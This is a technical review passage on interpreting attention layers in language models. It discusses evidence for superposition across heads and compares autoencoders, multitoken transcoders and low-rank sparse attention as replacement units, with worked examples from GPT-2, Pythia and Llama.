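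Anthropic's reports differ on how strong the evidence for superposition is. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported "significant evidence" of it. They trained two replacements for an attention layer, one in which each feature could draw on any mixture of heads and one in which each feature had to use a single head. At the same error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features were harder to interpret. *HeadVis*, which shares several authors with that report, describes superposition as suspected, with no confirmed example in a real language model.

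The two statements are compatible, because a feature that draws on several heads isn't necessarily in superposition. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that about 25% of their learned units were spread over several heads. One of these units, in Pythia-160M, predicts "you" by induction and draws almost equally on two heads. Both are ordinary induction heads, and each shows the behaviour by itself, so restricting the unit to one of them would reduce accuracy simply because both contribute to it. To confirm superposition, researchers would need a behaviour that is hard to recognise in any single head and becomes clear only when they view several together.

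Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, may come closer. They split each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces. Training favours pieces that are needed only a few at a time, and it requires the output to stay about the same when the others are removed, even if an adversary chooses which to remove. In the attention layers, these pieces typically span several heads. They describe attention to the previous token this way, so in their model even this simple job doesn't belong to one head. Whether it counts as superposition in Luger and colleagues' sense depends on how clearly the individual heads show it.

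### Units to replace heads

If heads are the wrong units, researchers need to find better ones. The three main proposals all learn a large number of units for a layer, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit can write along only one direction. They differ mainly in how they treat the attention pattern:

| Proposed unit | What it learns to reproduce | Where its attention pattern comes from |
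|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | The layer's output, from that same output | The original heads, left unexplained |
| Multitoken transcoder | The layer's output, from the stream at every position | A learned mixture of the original heads' patterns |
| Low-rank sparse attention | The layer's output, from the stream at every position | New queries and keys |

Attention-output autoencoders work on the weighted sums of values from all the heads of a layer, joined end to end. A feature's direction therefore has a section for each head, and its length indicates how much that head contributes. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues judged about 80% of sampled features interpretable. Replacing a layer's real output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit to prediction. The features revealed the role of "and" in the circuit for names, which the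 heads' attention patterns had not revealed. But the features can't explain why a head attended where it did.

They also divide induction into hundreds of features, such as "*board* is next by induction". This feature was accurate except at its weakest activations. In a million tokens, the researchers found 68 cases that fitted the pattern but did not activate the feature, often because the text gave a stronger reason to predict another word.

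**Multitoken transcoders** detect a feature at one position, move it to another, and write the result there. To move it, each feature $f$ has its own mixture of the original attention patterns:

$$A^{(f)} = \sum_{\text{heads}} w_{fh}\, A^{(h)}$$

The coefficients $w_{fh}$ can be negative. Jermyn and colleagues trained these units, with 100,000 features, on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s, and another tracked whether the text was about to reverse a negative sentiment. Because each feature has a fixed mixture of heads, researchers can see where its information comes from and where it goes, but the original attention patterns remain unexplained.

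Induction again splits into many features, but these have nearly identical mixtures of heads, so researchers can group them afterwards. Jermyn and colleagues expected many small groups for simple associations and a few large ones for copying, but they found a smooth range of sizes, with no natural boundary between narrow and broad behaviours.

**Low-rank sparse attention** replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. For Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, He and colleagues used about 6,000 per layer. For Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32, they used about 32,000. At most 64 are active at a position in Pythia and 128 in Llama. The new heads have their own queries and keys, shared within groups, so they can in principle help explain where attention goes.

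The method rediscovered name movers, attention sinks and heads that continue a sequence of numbers. It split induction into separate heads for last names, abbreviations, Italian text and single words. In Llama, it also split the reading of the numbers in "36+62=" among small heads. One responds if the first number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Labels for these heads were about as accurate as labels for autoencoder features. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, the heads scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and tied in 15.

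All three methods can separate the unrelated jobs of a polysemantic head, because those jobs involve different output directions. They can also bring together a feature that several heads produce jointly. However, as Luger and colleagues point out, they break up behaviours that need many output directions. Copying whatever followed the current token is one simple rule, but a unit that can write only "you" or only "board" can't express it. The answer-selection head would probably split in the same way, into one unit for multiple choice, another for sentiment, and so on, hiding its general function.

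The way a head matches queries to keys is no simpler. When He and colleagues gave their heads shorter queries and keys, the heads reproduced the layer much less accurately, which suggests that even a narrow behaviour can depend on comparing many properties at once. Luger and colleagues think that some behaviours may fit in two to six dimensions, a range researchers have handled before, while others may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. Researchers have little experience interpreting units that large.

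They therefore propose starting with a single head. For the line-width head, this would mean finding weights for three new heads, one each for years, split words and line breaks, and checking that their outputs add up to the original head's output.
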